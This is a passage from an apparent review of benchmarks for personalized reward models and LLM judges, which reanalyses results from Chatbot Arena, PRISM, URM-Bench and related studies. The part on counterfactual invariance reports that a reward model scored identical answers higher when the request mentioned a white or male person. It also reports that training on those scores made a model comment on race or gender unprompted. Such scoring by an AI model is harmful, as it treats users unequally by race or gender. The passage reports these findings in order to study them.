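| None | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 56.69 ± 4.05 | 51.65 ± 1.25 | 54.35 ± 1.24 |
| Demographics | – | – | 54.95 ± 1.24 | 53.89 ± 1.24 |
| Notes on past interactions | 58.10 ± 4.05 | 57.57 ± 4.05 | 50.86 ± 1.26 | 54.20 ± 1.24 |
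| SynthesizeMe persona | 57.39 ± 4.05 | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 51.12 ± 1.27 | 53.84 ± 1.25 |
| SynthesizeMe examples | 55.11 ± 4.05 | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 51.70 ± 1.25 | 57.76 ± 1.25 |
| Persona and examples | 57.92 ± 4.05 | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 51.52 ± 1.26 | 56.99 ± 1.25 |

The intervals are probably too narrow. Every Chatbot Arena percentage that Ryan and colleagues report for these judges corresponds to a whole number of correct verdicts out of 568, while the percentages for most of the fine-tuned reward models fit a total of 284. The test therefore seems to have 284 pairs, which each judge compared in both orders. The two verdicts on a pair are not independent, and with 284 independent pairs the margin would be closer to 5.7 points than 4. On PRISM, some pairs also share an answer, which further reduces the independence of the verdicts.

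Demographics raised the smallest judge's accuracy by 3.3 points but lowered the largest one's by half a point, well within the noise. With demographics, all three sizes scored between 53.9% and 55.0%, so the gain did little more than bring the smallest judge up to the largest one's accuracy without them. Even that gain may not come from the demographics, because this condition used a different prompt, taken from *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024). A control with the same prompt and another user's demographics would have shown whether the user's own demographics caused the gain.

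Past choices were more useful, at least to the 70B model. Examples raised its accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM, while a persona alone lowered both scores. Examples alone beat a persona alone in five of the six combinations of model size and dataset, all but the 8B model on Chatbot Arena, although some differences are tiny. The 8B model did best there, at 61.62%, with examples plus a persona written using instructions that Ryan and colleagues had optimized with the 70B model.

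One explanation is that a summary loses details that the original choices contain. But examples could also help by teaching the judge what people on this site like in general, perhaps longer answers or fewer refusals. Another user's votes might teach it the same thing, but Ryan and colleagues didn't try examples from other users.

Accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose by almost 0.8 points with each additional past choice, and five choices were enough to beat the judge without a profile. But longer histories could be tested only on users who had made enough choices, so the users changed along with the amount of history. Accuracy on PRISM didn't rise in the same way, possibly because its participants' extra choices mostly came from the same few conversations.

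With models from other developers, the complete method improved accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons. Most gains were between one and three points. For example, GPT-4o-mini rose from 56.07% to 58.90% on PRISM. The two exceptions were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on Chatbot Arena, which also had the highest scores without a profile.

### Training on everyone's votes

Ryan and colleagues also compared reward models that output a number or a probability. Three of these were existing methods for learning from a user's past choices:

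- **GPO** predicts the next choice with a small network that ignores the order of the past ones. Its inventors designed it to predict how groups answer surveys, so Ryan and colleagues had to adapt it to pairs of answers.
- **VPL** treats the user's taste as a hidden variable. Its encoder reads the past choices and outputs a mean and a variance, which represent a best guess and its uncertainty. In training, the reward model receives a random draw from that range, and in testing it receives the mean.
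- **PAL** represents the user as a mixture of prototypes.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model in the fourth row gets no information about the user.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 53.87 ± 4.14 | 56.69 ± 4.05 | 55.26 ± 1.25 | 56.48 ± 1.24 |
| VPL | 56.69 ± 5.81 | 54.93 ± 5.71 | 58.26 ± 1.75 | 58.23 ± 1.75 |
| PAL | 60.56 ± 5.63 | 56.69 ± 5.81 | 56.81 ± 1.75 | 54.23 ± 1.73 |
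| Bradley-Terry, no profile | 69.01 ± 5.28 | 68.31 ± 5.46 | 61.66 ± 1.70 | 64.29 ± 1.73 |
| Bradley-Terry, persona | 69.01 ± 5.46 | 67.25 ± 5.46 | 61.53 ± 1.75 | 63.11 ± 1.70 |
| Bradley-Terry, persona and examples | 66.55 ± 5.46 | 69.72 ± 5.28 | 61.24 ± 1.70 | 62.74 ± 1.73 |

The model with no profile beats all three personalized methods, by 8 to 15 points on Chatbot Arena and 3 to 10 on PRISM. This is the paper's most important result for interpreting scores on this benchmark, because it shows that a reward model can reach almost 70% on real users' choices without any information about the users.

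The comparison isn't quite fair to the personalized methods. The Bradley-Terry model could train on the unfiltered data (23,025 Chatbot Arena pairs and 43,532 PRISM pairs) because it doesn't need several choices from each user. The other three apparently trained only on the filtered data, which for Chatbot Arena covers just 23 training users. Their low scores may reflect a lack of data more than a weakness in the methods.

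The result does show that the third filter, which removed the pairs that five judges found obvious, left a good deal of shared taste for a model trained on thousands of similar votes to find. Some of that may not be taste, because Chatbot Arena's models differed in ability and a reward model could learn to recognize the better ones by their style.

Adding SynthesizeMe to the Bradley-Terry model barely changed its accuracy. At 70 billion parameters, accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 71.48% to 72.18%, or from 203 correct pairs to 205. On PRISM, the best version rose from 63.50% to 64.03%. Ryan and colleagues report the combination as the top performer but acknowledge that these gains fall within the confidence intervals, and they recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for LLM judges.

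### P-GenRM and P-Check

Two papers from 2026 report higher scores. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative reward model that reads three of the user's past choices, infers what the user wants in the current situation, writes a weighted list of criteria and scores both answers against it. The same user might get different criteria for a music recommendation and a question about moral responsibility.

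Training has three stages. First, the model imitates evaluations written by OpenAI's o3. In the second stage, which uses reinforcement learning, the model earns 1 point for ranking the user's choice higher and up to half a point for covering the user's stated preferences, or synthetic ones if the user stated none. The last stage gradually adds harder pairs and drops the half-point reward for covering preferences.

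At test time the model can score each answer many times and average the results. It can also score the answer using similar users' past choices in place of the user's own. The final score is the average from the user's own history plus the average from the similar users' histories.

In *P-Check*, Seo and Lee (2026) train a small model to write a checklist for each request, based on a summary of the user's history. The model labels every criterion essential, important or optional, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. A separate judge grades each answer from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the weighted sum is the reward. To set the weights in training, Seo and Lee have language models write answers for three users with very different tastes. They measure how much closer the rejected answers come to the chosen one when a criterion is removed. A criterion that every good answer meets should therefore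 get little weight.

The next table compares models based on 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama. Zhang and colleagues report standard errors, so their margins below are 1.96 times the published figures, which gives 95% intervals. The P-Check figures come from the January 2026 version of the paper.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, no profile (Ryan and colleagues) | 68.31 ± 5.46 | 64.29 ± 1.73 |
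| Bradley-Terry, no profile (Zhang and colleagues) | 67.21 ± 4.06 | 63.27 ± 1.22 |
| P-GenRM | 72.68 ± 3.63 | 65.32 ± 1.10 |
| P-GenRM, 16 scorings plus 8 similar users | 75.92 ± 3.33 | 68.06 ± 1.35 |
| P-Check, trained on PRISM only | 61.56 ± 2.85 | 65.11 ± 1.44 |

These scores may not all come from the same test pairs. Seo and Lee test only on users who were not in the training data, and most of their PRISM baselines match Ryan and colleagues' to two decimals, so the two papers probably share a PRISM test set. Zhang and colleagues describe their test data as covering 131 and 720 users, which are the totals before any split. Their breakdown of the PRISM results implies about 7,700 samples, assuming it uses their usual 50 groups of users, while Ryan and colleagues' intervals imply only about 3,100 test pairs. Zhang and colleagues reran the earlier methods themselves, so comparisons within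 their paper are safer than those with Ryan and colleagues' figures.

In that paper, P-GenRM beats the Bradley-Terry model by 5.5 points on Chatbot Arena and 2.1 on PRISM. Some of this gain may come from P-GenRM writing out its reasoning before it scores, rather than from information about the user. In Hong and colleagues' experiments on a Chinese assistant's logs, switching to a generative format raised accuracy by 17 points without any profile. The right comparison would be with P-GenRM trained without past choices, which Zhang and colleagues don't report.

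Another of their results is better evidence of genuine conditioning. When P-GenRM used only the histories of the eight most similar users, its accuracy fell from 72.68% to 66.90% on Chatbot Arena and from 65.32% to 57.65% on PRISM. Accuracy fell even though averaging over several scorings normally helps. This test resembles swapping profiles between two engineers, where a model that relies on what engineers usually want would be just as accurate after the swap. However, the user's own history may also help because it is closer in topic to the new request, so the drop may not be due to taste alone.

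P-GenRM scored 59.78% on Chatbot Arena with one past choice, 64.62% with two, 72.68% with three and 72.50% with four. Zhang and colleagues reason that three is the minimum needed to see a consistent pattern. It's odd, though, that the score rose eight points with the third choice and then stopped rising, and that a trained model with one or two choices did worse than a Bradley-Terry model with none.

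Similar users contribute little to the gain from repeated scoring. Scoring 32 times from the user's own history gave 75.59% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 75.92% for the best mixture. Averaging reduces random variation in the verdicts, which would also help a judge that ignored the user.

Zhang and colleagues also tested which facts about PRISM users help o3, using 15% of the data. It scored 62.42% with no user information, 63.34% with demographics, 64.24% with the user's stated preferences and 64.02% after inferring a persona. A typical stated preference is that the AI should be kind, respectful and truthful, which rarely decides between two competent answers. The prompts for demographics and stated preferences also include past choices, so even these small gains may not come from the added facts. In their main comparison, o3 without user information scored 56.34% on PRISM, about six points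 lower than in this test. The reason isn't clear, but the difference is larger than any of the gains.

P-Check scored 65.11% on PRISM, while the same judge without a checklist scored 52.80%. But Seo and Lee did not compare P-Check with a Bradley-Terry reward model given no user profile. Ryan and colleagues' version of that model scored 64.29%, less than one point below P-Check. The form of the guidance does seem to matter, because the judge scored only 55.47% when it was given free-form reasons instead of a checklist, written by a model that Seo and Lee trained on the same user information.

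Ryan and colleagues' 8B Bradley-Terry model with a persona and examples scored 69.72% on Chatbot Arena after training on votes from that site. Seo and Lee trained the same kind of model only on PRISM, and it scored 56.42% on Chatbot Arena. Most of the advantage that Ryan and colleagues' model had over an untrained judge therefore came from training on other visitors' votes on the same site. P-Check scored higher than the PRISM-trained model, at 61.56%, and with GPT-4o as the judge it reached 69.36%, up from 60.06% without the checklist.

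### Why the scores are lower than with invented users

GPT-4.1 picked the right answer for 80% of PersonaFeedback's pairs, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 90% on RPR when it was given the criterion. On PersonalRewardBench, the best score for a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge with no extra training was 61.97% in Ryan and colleagues' experiments and 65.55% in Zhang and colleagues'. These scores are lower partly because the filter removes the easiest pairs.

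How the answers were produced probably matters as much. In tests with invented users, a model usually writes at least one answer to fit the profile or criterion, so the profile can explain the difference between the answers. Chatbot Arena's models received no information about the visitor. Their answers may differ in accuracy, tone, length and format at once, and the visitor's earlier votes may have no bearing on any of these.

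In an experiment by Seo and Lee, GPT-4o took requests from 100 PRISM users and wrote one checklist that justified the answer the user chose and another that justified the answer they rejected. People checked that both lists were plausible given the user's history, and corrected or replaced those that weren't. Four language models then read the history and the request and tried to pick the list that justified the user's choice, but did barely better than chance. When the models instead received a checklist made from the user's other choices on the same request, they picked the preferred answer more than 80% of the time.

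Seo and Lee conclude that language models struggle to infer a user's criteria. They may be right, but the human check suggests another explanation. If people find both lists consistent with the history, the history may not determine which answer the user will prefer, and a stronger model would not do much better with the same information.

Finally, real users, unlike invented ones, sometimes change their minds, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. If every pair in this benchmark were as close a call as the "slightly better" pairs in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the highest expected score would be 71%, even for a model with complete information about the user. P-GenRM scores 75.92% on Chatbot Arena, so visitors' votes there are probably somewhat more consistent. The actual limit depends on how often these users would repeat their own choices, and measuring that would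 require showing them the same pairs again.

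## Experiments that remove, scramble or swap the profile

PersonaFeedback and Personalized RewardBench include some comparisons with and without a profile. Three studies from 2026 go further by keeping the answers fixed and changing the user information the model gets from the profile.

### The profiles and labels in URM-Bench

Hong and colleagues built two tests from conversations that users of a Chinese AI assistant had opted in to share. UXBench Pro tests assistants on 1,000 requests, while URM-Bench uses 800 preference pairs to test the reward models and LLM judges that grade those assistants. Both use the seven-part profile introduced earlier, and the table shows how Hong and colleagues derive and classify each part.

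| Part of the profile | Where it comes from | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback habit | Likes, dislikes and similar actions over 30 days | Silent, light, critical, lenient, expressive |
| Age | Age range on the account | 18 or under, 19–30, 31–50, 51 or over |
| Device tier | Price of the phone, adjusted upward for signs of wealth | Low, middle, high, flagship |
| AI use | Prompts sent in 30 days, and rival AI apps installed | Light, regular, heavy |
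| Role | Life stage, from account data and conversations | Student, working age, parent, retired |
| Region | City of residence | Major city, town, rural |
| Schooling | The platform's education data | Low, middle, higher |

A "critical" user, for example, is someone who gave at least two negative signals in 30 days and had fewer than 20% positive signals. A judge can infer from this label that the user is hard to please, but not what they would like.

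The labels are first-person, since they come from the users' own logged choices. Ten annotators also picked the answer they preferred in each pair, but only to provide a human score for comparison. They saw the conversation and the two answers without the profile, and they agreed with the user 82.7% of the time. (This figure may be somewhat inflated. Hong and colleagues call the pairs "human-verified", and reviewers who discarded choices that looked wrong to them would have raised it.)

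Hong and colleagues sorted the pairs into four groups of 200 by what made the user's choice the better answer. The table shows the pairwise accuracy, in percent, of their best reward model (the side-by-side generative one). It also shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they gave the profile to that model and 18 LLM judges.

| What the better answer did | Reward model, no profile | Reward model, profile | Average change, all 19 models | People, no profile |
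|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognized the user's present state | 86.5 | 86.5 | −0.7 | 87.0 |
| Inferred an underlying need | 80.5 | 80.5 | −1.9 | 80.2 |
| Suited the user's preferred style | 62.0 | 76.0 | +10.7 | 80.7 |
| Respected a long-term preference | 78.5 | 84.5 | +1.7 | 82.9 |

The reward model's overall accuracy rose from 76.9% to 81.9%, and 17 of the 18 judges also improved overall. Nearly all of the benefit was in style, where every model improved. Only ten of the 19 models improved on long-term preferences, where one might expect a profile to help most. That makes sense because the profile records a person's phone and schooling but none of their preferences.

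Hong and colleagues conclude that a profile is most useful when the conversation doesn't reveal which answer fits the user. The human scores complicate this conclusion, because people who never saw the profile picked the right style 80.7% of the time, while the 18 judges averaged 53.6% without it. Most of the information must have been in the conversation and the answers, so the profile may have helped the judges notice something they could have worked out anyway, such as that the user writes like a specialist.

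Changing the profile is a better check on whether its content matters. When Hong and colleagues gave their reward model a profile with no meaningful content, its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Reversing all seven parts of the profile changed accuracy by 7.3 points overall and 17.4 points on style pairs. Changing only the user's expertise shifted accuracy on style pairs by 11 points, and changing geography had essentially no effect.

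So the model responds to the profile's content, and the gain doesn't come only from having extra text in the prompt. But neither a reversal nor a swap between users from different groups can separate genuine conditioning from stereotype matching. Hong and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether the model interpreted technical proficiency appropriately, and found no significant effect in 258 pairs. They acknowledge that a model can be sensitive to a profile without interpreting it correctly.

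### What remains after scrambling

For UXBench Pro, Hong and colleagues had seven assistants answer every request with and without the user's profile. Their reward model then chose between the two answers. They changed the information given to the reward model while keeping the answers the same.

| What the evaluator saw | How often it preferred the answer written without the profile |
|---|---|
| No profile | 62.5% |
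| A scrambled profile | about 59.2% |
| The user's true profile | 54.8% |

The true profile moved the evaluator 7.7 points toward the personalized answers. The middle figure follows from the reported result that scrambling removed 57% of this shift, or about 4.4 points. The other 3.3 points remained even though the profile no longer described the right person.

Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that the shift came from matching the profile to the user rather than from the presence of profile text. It would be more accurate to attribute 57% of the shift to matching. The rest might arise because any persona makes an answer with personal touches look more appropriate. Hong and colleagues don't explain how they scrambled the profiles. If they used other real users' profiles, many of those would resemble the true one by chance, and that figure would understate the role of matching.

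Even with the true profile, the evaluator preferred the unpersonalized answer slightly more often than not. Length may be part of the reason. Six of the seven assistants systematically shortened their answers when they had the profile, and the more an assistant shortened them, the less the evaluator favored them (a correlation of 0.96 across the seven). The exception, GPT-5.5, was also the only assistant whose personalized answers won for every kind of user. It's a little odd that shorter answers did badly, since verbosity was one of the most common reasons the original users were dissatisfied. The assistants may have cut useful content along with the padding.

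The results also varied a lot with the user's feedback habit. An evaluator with the true profile chose the personalized answer 62.8% of the time for expressive users and 61.3% for critical ones, but only 39.5% for silent users and 38.1% for those who gave light feedback. These last two groups make up 65.6% of the sample, which brings the overall figure down to 45.2%. If all five groups were weighted equally, it would be 49.9%, or no preference.

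These percentages are the evaluator's predictions after reading that someone is, for example, "critical and dislike-prone". Hong and colleagues describe them as the preferences of expressive or silent users, but no user saw the new answers. The predictions are especially hard to check for silent users, who give very little feedback.

As noted earlier, matching the profile to the user accounted for 66% of the effect among expressive users and 34% among silent ones. Profiles may be more informative to the evaluator when they describe people who give a lot of feedback. Scrambling may also change less for silent users because they are more common. If a scrambled profile comes from a random person, expressive users, who are rare, will usually receive one with a different feedback habit, while silent users will more often receive one with the same habit. Scrambling would then appear to matter less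 for silent users even if the evaluator used everyone's profile equally well.

The profile also helped less when the evaluator had other evidence about the user. Personalized answers won 50.2% of comparisons at the start of a conversation and 41.2% when there was earlier dialogue. This fits the human results on URM-Bench, since a conversation often reveals the information a profile would add.

### The same answer under seven descriptions

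When a reward model scores each answer separately, researchers can run a more direct experiment by keeping the answer the same and changing only the description of the user. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) did this with psychological profiles in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*. They argue that the same answer to the same question should receive the same score regardless of the user's psychology, a property they call state-invariance.

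Harry and colleagues built their profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 people. GPT-4o filled in personality and values questionnaires as if it were whoever wrote each post, and a clustering method sorted the results into six types. They report that about 73% of the variation in these profiles is between posts by the same person, and criticize fixed personas for ignoring it. But they derived each profile in two ways, and the two versions of a trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, so much of the variation may be measurement noise.

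The reward model experiment doesn't depend on that result. It used 127 questions, 77 from an international opinion survey and 50 about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend that their haircut looks bad. GPT-4o answered each question once, without a profile. Three reward models then scored each answer under seven conditions, one with no profile and six with a card describing one of the types.

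The table gives the change from the no-profile score as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A value of −1 means that adding the card lowered the average score by one standard deviation.

| User described as | Skywork | ArmoRM | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven and assertive | −1.02 | +0.31 | −1.11 |
| Supportive and conventional | −1.02 | +0.58 | −0.90 |
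| Risk-seeking and detached | −1.12 | +0.61 | −1.16 |
| Nonconformist and skeptical | −1.07 | +0.71 | −0.89 |
| Distressed and vulnerable | −1.12 | +0.76 | −1.08 |
| Self-actualized | −1.09 | +0.77 | −0.91 |

These shifts are large and in opposite directions, even though all 127 answers were identical across the conditions. Harry and colleagues emphasize the distressed user, whom they say one model favors most and another penalizes most. They warn that an assistant trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritize vulnerable users, and one trained with Skywork would learn to deprioritize them.

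The table doesn't support such a specific claim. ArmoRM raised the score for every type, and the self-actualized user did marginally better than the distressed one. Skywork lowered the score for every type by nearly the same amount, between 1.02 and 1.12. The models differ mostly in how they react to having a card at all. The card is a long list of scale scores and guidance placed before the question, and reward models rarely see anything like it in training. The experiment did not include an equally long card with no psychological content, which would show how much of the shift comes from the format.

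The differences between types are more relevant to personalization, and they are smaller. For ArmoRM, the distressed user's score is 0.45 standard deviations above the driven user's. For Skywork, it is 0.10 below. The models disagree about these two users, but much less than the comparison with no profile suggests.

### The same answer for a different race or gender

In another version of this experiment, the two prompts are almost identical, so the format can't explain a difference. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built pairs of requests that differ only in whether they describe a person as black or white, or as female or male. The experiment used 1,737 pairs in which this difference shouldn't affect the answer, such as requests for cooking instructions.

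A small language model wrote 16 answers to each request. Demir and colleagues kept the answers with no gendered or racial wording that needed changing, and scored each one under both versions of the request. They used a newer Skywork reward model than Harry and colleagues did.

| | White version minus black version | Male version minus female version |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in score | +0.243 | +0.236 |
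| Answers written for the white or male version | +0.331 | +0.379 |
| Answers written for the black or female version | +0.153 | +0.088 |
| Share of comparisons in which the white or male version scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |

The same answer received a higher score when the request mentioned a white or male person. Demir and colleagues split this change into two parts. The first is an average shift of about 0.24 across all answers, whichever version of the request they were written for. The second is a bonus for answers scored under the version they were written for. This bonus is 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, half the difference between the second and third rows.

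Only the bonus affects which answer scores higher. If the scores of two answers to the same request differ by 0.24, the reward model predicts that people would choose the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. This doesn't apply to answers to different requests, because Bradley-Terry training never compares them.

The bonus has a small effect on rankings on average. Suppose one answer is written for the white version of a request and another for the black version, and their scores tie when averaged over both versions. With the race bonus, each answer has a predicted 52% chance of being preferred under the version it was written for. The equivalent figure for the gender bonus is 54%. Individual cases can be more extreme, since the average size of the race shift was 0.508 ignoring direction, about twice the average when direction is counted.

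Small differences in ranking can still build up during training. Demir and colleagues trained a model for 1,000 steps with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. The answers to the two versions of a request were nearly equivalent under the reward model at the start, but they drifted apart. Training also made the model more likely to comment on race or gender when nobody had asked.

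### Score shifts and ranking shifts

These two experiments measure how a score changes when the user changes. A personalization benchmark measures whether the ranking changes. Since only the gap between two answers' scores matters for their ranking, a profile that adds the same constant to both leaves the ranking as it was, however large the constant is. To see whether a profile affects the ranking, a tester has to score at least two answers for each of two users, u and v, and compare the gaps. If r(u, A) is the score of answer A for user u, then

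change in gap = [r(u, A) − r(u, B)] − [r(v, A) − r(v, B)]

Here are two imaginary reward models.

| | A for user u | B for user u | A for user v | B for user v | Change in A's score | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a large score shift | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Model with a small score shift | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Harry and colleagues' test would flag the model with the large shift, even though it ranks the answers identically for both users, and would barely register the model that reverses the ranking. Their experiment scored only one answer per question, so it can't show whether any of the three reward models would have ranked answers differently for a distressed user.

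For the same reason, their warning about training is overstated. GRPO and Best-of-N sampling compare answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus for vulnerable users cancels out. The bonus would matter if a developer compared scores across users, for instance by showing only answers that score above 2.0, or by using average scores to check whether an assistant serves one group worse than another. With the 2.0 cutoff, user v in the example would never see answer A, although the model ranks it first.

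### Whether the user should affect the score

The experiments also rest on different standards for a good reward model. On URM-Bench, a model does well if its ranking matches the user's choices, and using the user's schooling or age can help. Demir and colleagues consider it a fault for a model to respond to a person's race or gender when it is irrelevant to the request. Harry and colleagues go further and want the score to ignore the user's psychology altogether.

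Harry and colleagues' rule conflicts with their wish for assistants to adapt to users, as a professor does who reassures an anxious student before explaining anything but answers a confident student directly. If a reward model followed the rule for every possible answer, the same answer would score best for both students, and training on those scores would teach the assistant to give it to both. Harry and colleagues even wrote their 50 dilemmas so that the appropriate answer depends on the user's psychology, so it is strange to require identical scores on them.

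Their concern is reasonable, since a professor shouldn't get worse marks for having anxious students. A weaker rule, requiring only that answers average the same score for each student, would address it. For example, a reassuring answer could score 2 and a direct one 1 for the anxious student, with the scores reversed for the confident student. Both students' answers would average 1.5, so neither student would be at a disadvantage, but the ranking would still depend on what each one needs.

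Demir and colleagues' approach is more practical because they decide for each pair of requests whether the answers should differ. They label 1,737 of their 2,582 pairs as needing the same answer apart from names and pronouns, and 379 as needing different answers, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, such as requests for advice before a blind date, either is acceptable. A language model assigned the labels under a policy written with domain experts, and Demir and colleagues admit that the labels involve contestable judgments about when a person's background should matter.

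The disagreement is mostly about attributes. Few people would object if a reward model ranked short answers higher for a user who had asked for them. Ranking simple answers higher for someone because of their schooling is less comfortable, even if it raises accuracy on average. The logged choices in URM-Bench show that the assumption was often right for that sample. They would also show how often it was wrong for counter-typical users, but Hong and colleagues don't report accuracy for those users separately.

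### When a preference doesn't apply

Even a preference the user has stated outright shouldn't affect every answer. Two 2026 benchmarks test this, but in assistants rather than reward models.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) keeps the preference and the request the same and changes only the situation. In one item, a user who will drink coffee only if it is single-origin and poured by hand asks what to order at a market. In one situation, the user has plenty of credit on a payment wristband, so the preference should guide the answer. In the other, the credit covers only coffee from a self-serve urn. *PairPref* has 1,227 such pairs of situations, covering 45 preferences.

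The assistant sees the preference among 16 stored memories and handles each situation separately. In one track, it picks from four replies: one follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without saying so, and one is off topic. In the other track, it writes its own answer. A pair counts as a success only if the assistant handles both situations properly. The table gives percentages for four of the eight assistants.

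| | Picked the preference when it applied | Picked it when it didn't | Both situations right, picking | Both situations right, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.4 | 11.5 | 66.4 | 9.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 14.7 | 57.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.9 | 22.9 | 57.9 | 18.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | 75.1 | 57.4 | 23.6 | 3.6 |
| Picking at random | 25 | 25 | 12.5 | – |

Most assistants picked a suitable reply in both situations more than half the time, but they rarely wrote suitable replies for both. In 71% to 92% of the written pairs, the assistant used the preference in both situations. Claude Opus 5 picked the right coffee both times, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user who had little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

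The gap between picking and writing is probably smaller than it looks, because the scoring is stricter for written answers. An assistant can succeed in the picking track by choosing the reply that mentions the preference and then departs from it. In a written answer, even implicit reliance on the preference counts as using it, as judged by a single language model. Lu and colleagues also exclude pairs where an answer covers both possibilities, such as one drink if the user is alone and another with company, though some users would find such an answer helpful. Still, these choices are unlikely to explain a drop from 66.4% to 9.3%.

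Filtering memories for relevance doesn't solve the problem. A classifier that saw only the preference and the request marked the preference for use in both situations 99.4% of the time. This is expected, because a coffee preference is relevant to a coffee order in either situation. A stricter instruction raised GPT-6 Astra's success in writing from 17.9% to 26.8%.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) presents RPEval, a benchmark that gives a model a user's preference and a request. The model must decide whether to ignore the preference, use it to support the answer alongside general suggestions, or let it dominate the answer. If a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for something to fall asleep to, the model should ignore the preference.

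| Percent correct | Ignore | Support | Dominate | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 38 |

The models did worst when they had to ignore a preference, even though they were instructed to consider whether it applied. When the prompt contained three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them 75% of the time, and no model did so more than 12% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but four models from three developers aren't enough to establish a trend. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, though the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all. These models are also older than the ones in PairPref.

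Feng and colleagues' remedy is to have the model consider how a user with this preference would have phrased the request. In their notation, m is the remembered preference, q is the request and i is what the user wants:

P(i given m and q) ∝ P(q given i and m) × P(i given m)

Suppose the music lover wants rhythmic tracks 80% of the time and calm ones 20% of the time. They ask for help falling asleep 2% of the time when they want rhythmic tracks and 30% of the time when they want calm ones. Multiplying these rates gives 0.016 for rhythmic and 0.06 for calm, so when they ask for help falling asleep, the chance that they want rhythmic music is 0.016/0.076, or about 21%. They still prefer rhythmic music in general, but the wording of this request outweighs that preference. Feng and colleagues report that their method improved the accuracy of these judgments by about 35%.

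PairPref's picking track could become a reward model test with little extra work, because the four replies are already fixed. A reward model would score all four in both situations, and would pass if it ranked the reply that follows the preference first only in the situation where the preference applies. For now, the closest evidence about evaluators comes from URM-Bench, where the profile made 11 of the 19 models less accurate at recognizing which answer met the user's underlying need. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell the most, from 62.5% to 51.0%. Most of the declines could be due to chance, and the profiles contained no stated preferences, so this is only weak evidence that evaluators overuse what they know about a user.

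## How well personas predict what a person prefers

People who design tests with invented users assume that a persona is enough to determine which answer the person would prefer. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) compared LLM judges' guesses from personas with what real people had chosen or written. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it also tested how well other people could guess from the same personas.

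### Four datasets, only one with AI answers

Dong and colleagues gave each judge two options and a persona of mostly demographic attributes, then asked which option belonged to the person. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Dataset | The two options | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | Posts by the person and by someone similar | 94.6% |
| PRISM | AI answers, one of which the person rated higher | 72.8% |
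| OpinionQA | Answers to a US survey question | 63.5% |
| Empathetic Conversation | Two people's essays about the same news article | 59.1% |

GPT-4 had the highest average of the four models in the study, at 72.5%, but its average would be 65.1% without Personal Reddit. Earlier work had found that ordinary LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, so Dong and colleagues conclude that judges with personas are less reliable than researchers had assumed.

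The average combines tasks that have little in common. Only PRISM involves a choice between AI answers, which is what a reward model has to predict. OpinionQA is about survey responses, and in the other two datasets the judge has to identify an author.

Personal Reddit is easy because the posts often contain clues to the answer. The dataset was designed to test whether models can infer personal facts from what people write. For example, someone who mentions watching *Twin Peaks* after school was probably a student in about 1990, so a judge given the person's age only has to match it to the post. Dong and colleagues consider this closer to textual entailment (checking whether one text follows from another) than to personalization. They compare it to being told that a persona enjoys the outdoors, then choosing between an answer about a love of hiking and one about watching films at home.

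The same criticism applies to tests with invented users in which a model wrote only one of the two answers from the persona.

The news articles in Empathetic Conversation are mostly upsetting, and people react to them in similar ways, so the two essays may contain few clues about who wrote them.

### Persona sparsity

Dong and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to "persona sparsity", meaning that the persona may contain nothing relevant to the question. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, reveals little about what they like to drink. They cite an earlier paper by two of them, Hu and Collier's *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024), for the point that persona variables aren't useful for every task. Collecting more variables isn't an easy fix, because researchers rarely know in advance which ones will matter.

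Profiles taken from people's real behavior can be sparse too. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) had a language model summarize the posts of 826 users of Bluesky, a social network. Almost a third of the profiles contained no words related to music, and only 8% named an artist or a track. Yet in data from the music service Last.fm, 56% of the items that users liked shared an artist with something in their history. Most of the Bluesky profiles therefore lacked the most useful information for predicting someone's taste in music, which is the artists they have listened to before.

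If the scores are low because the personas are sparse, removing attributes should lower the scores further. Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4. The table combines their counts for confident and less confident judgments.

| Persona | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5% | 57.5% |
| Religion only | 72.7% | 58.8% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 70.6% | 61.2% |
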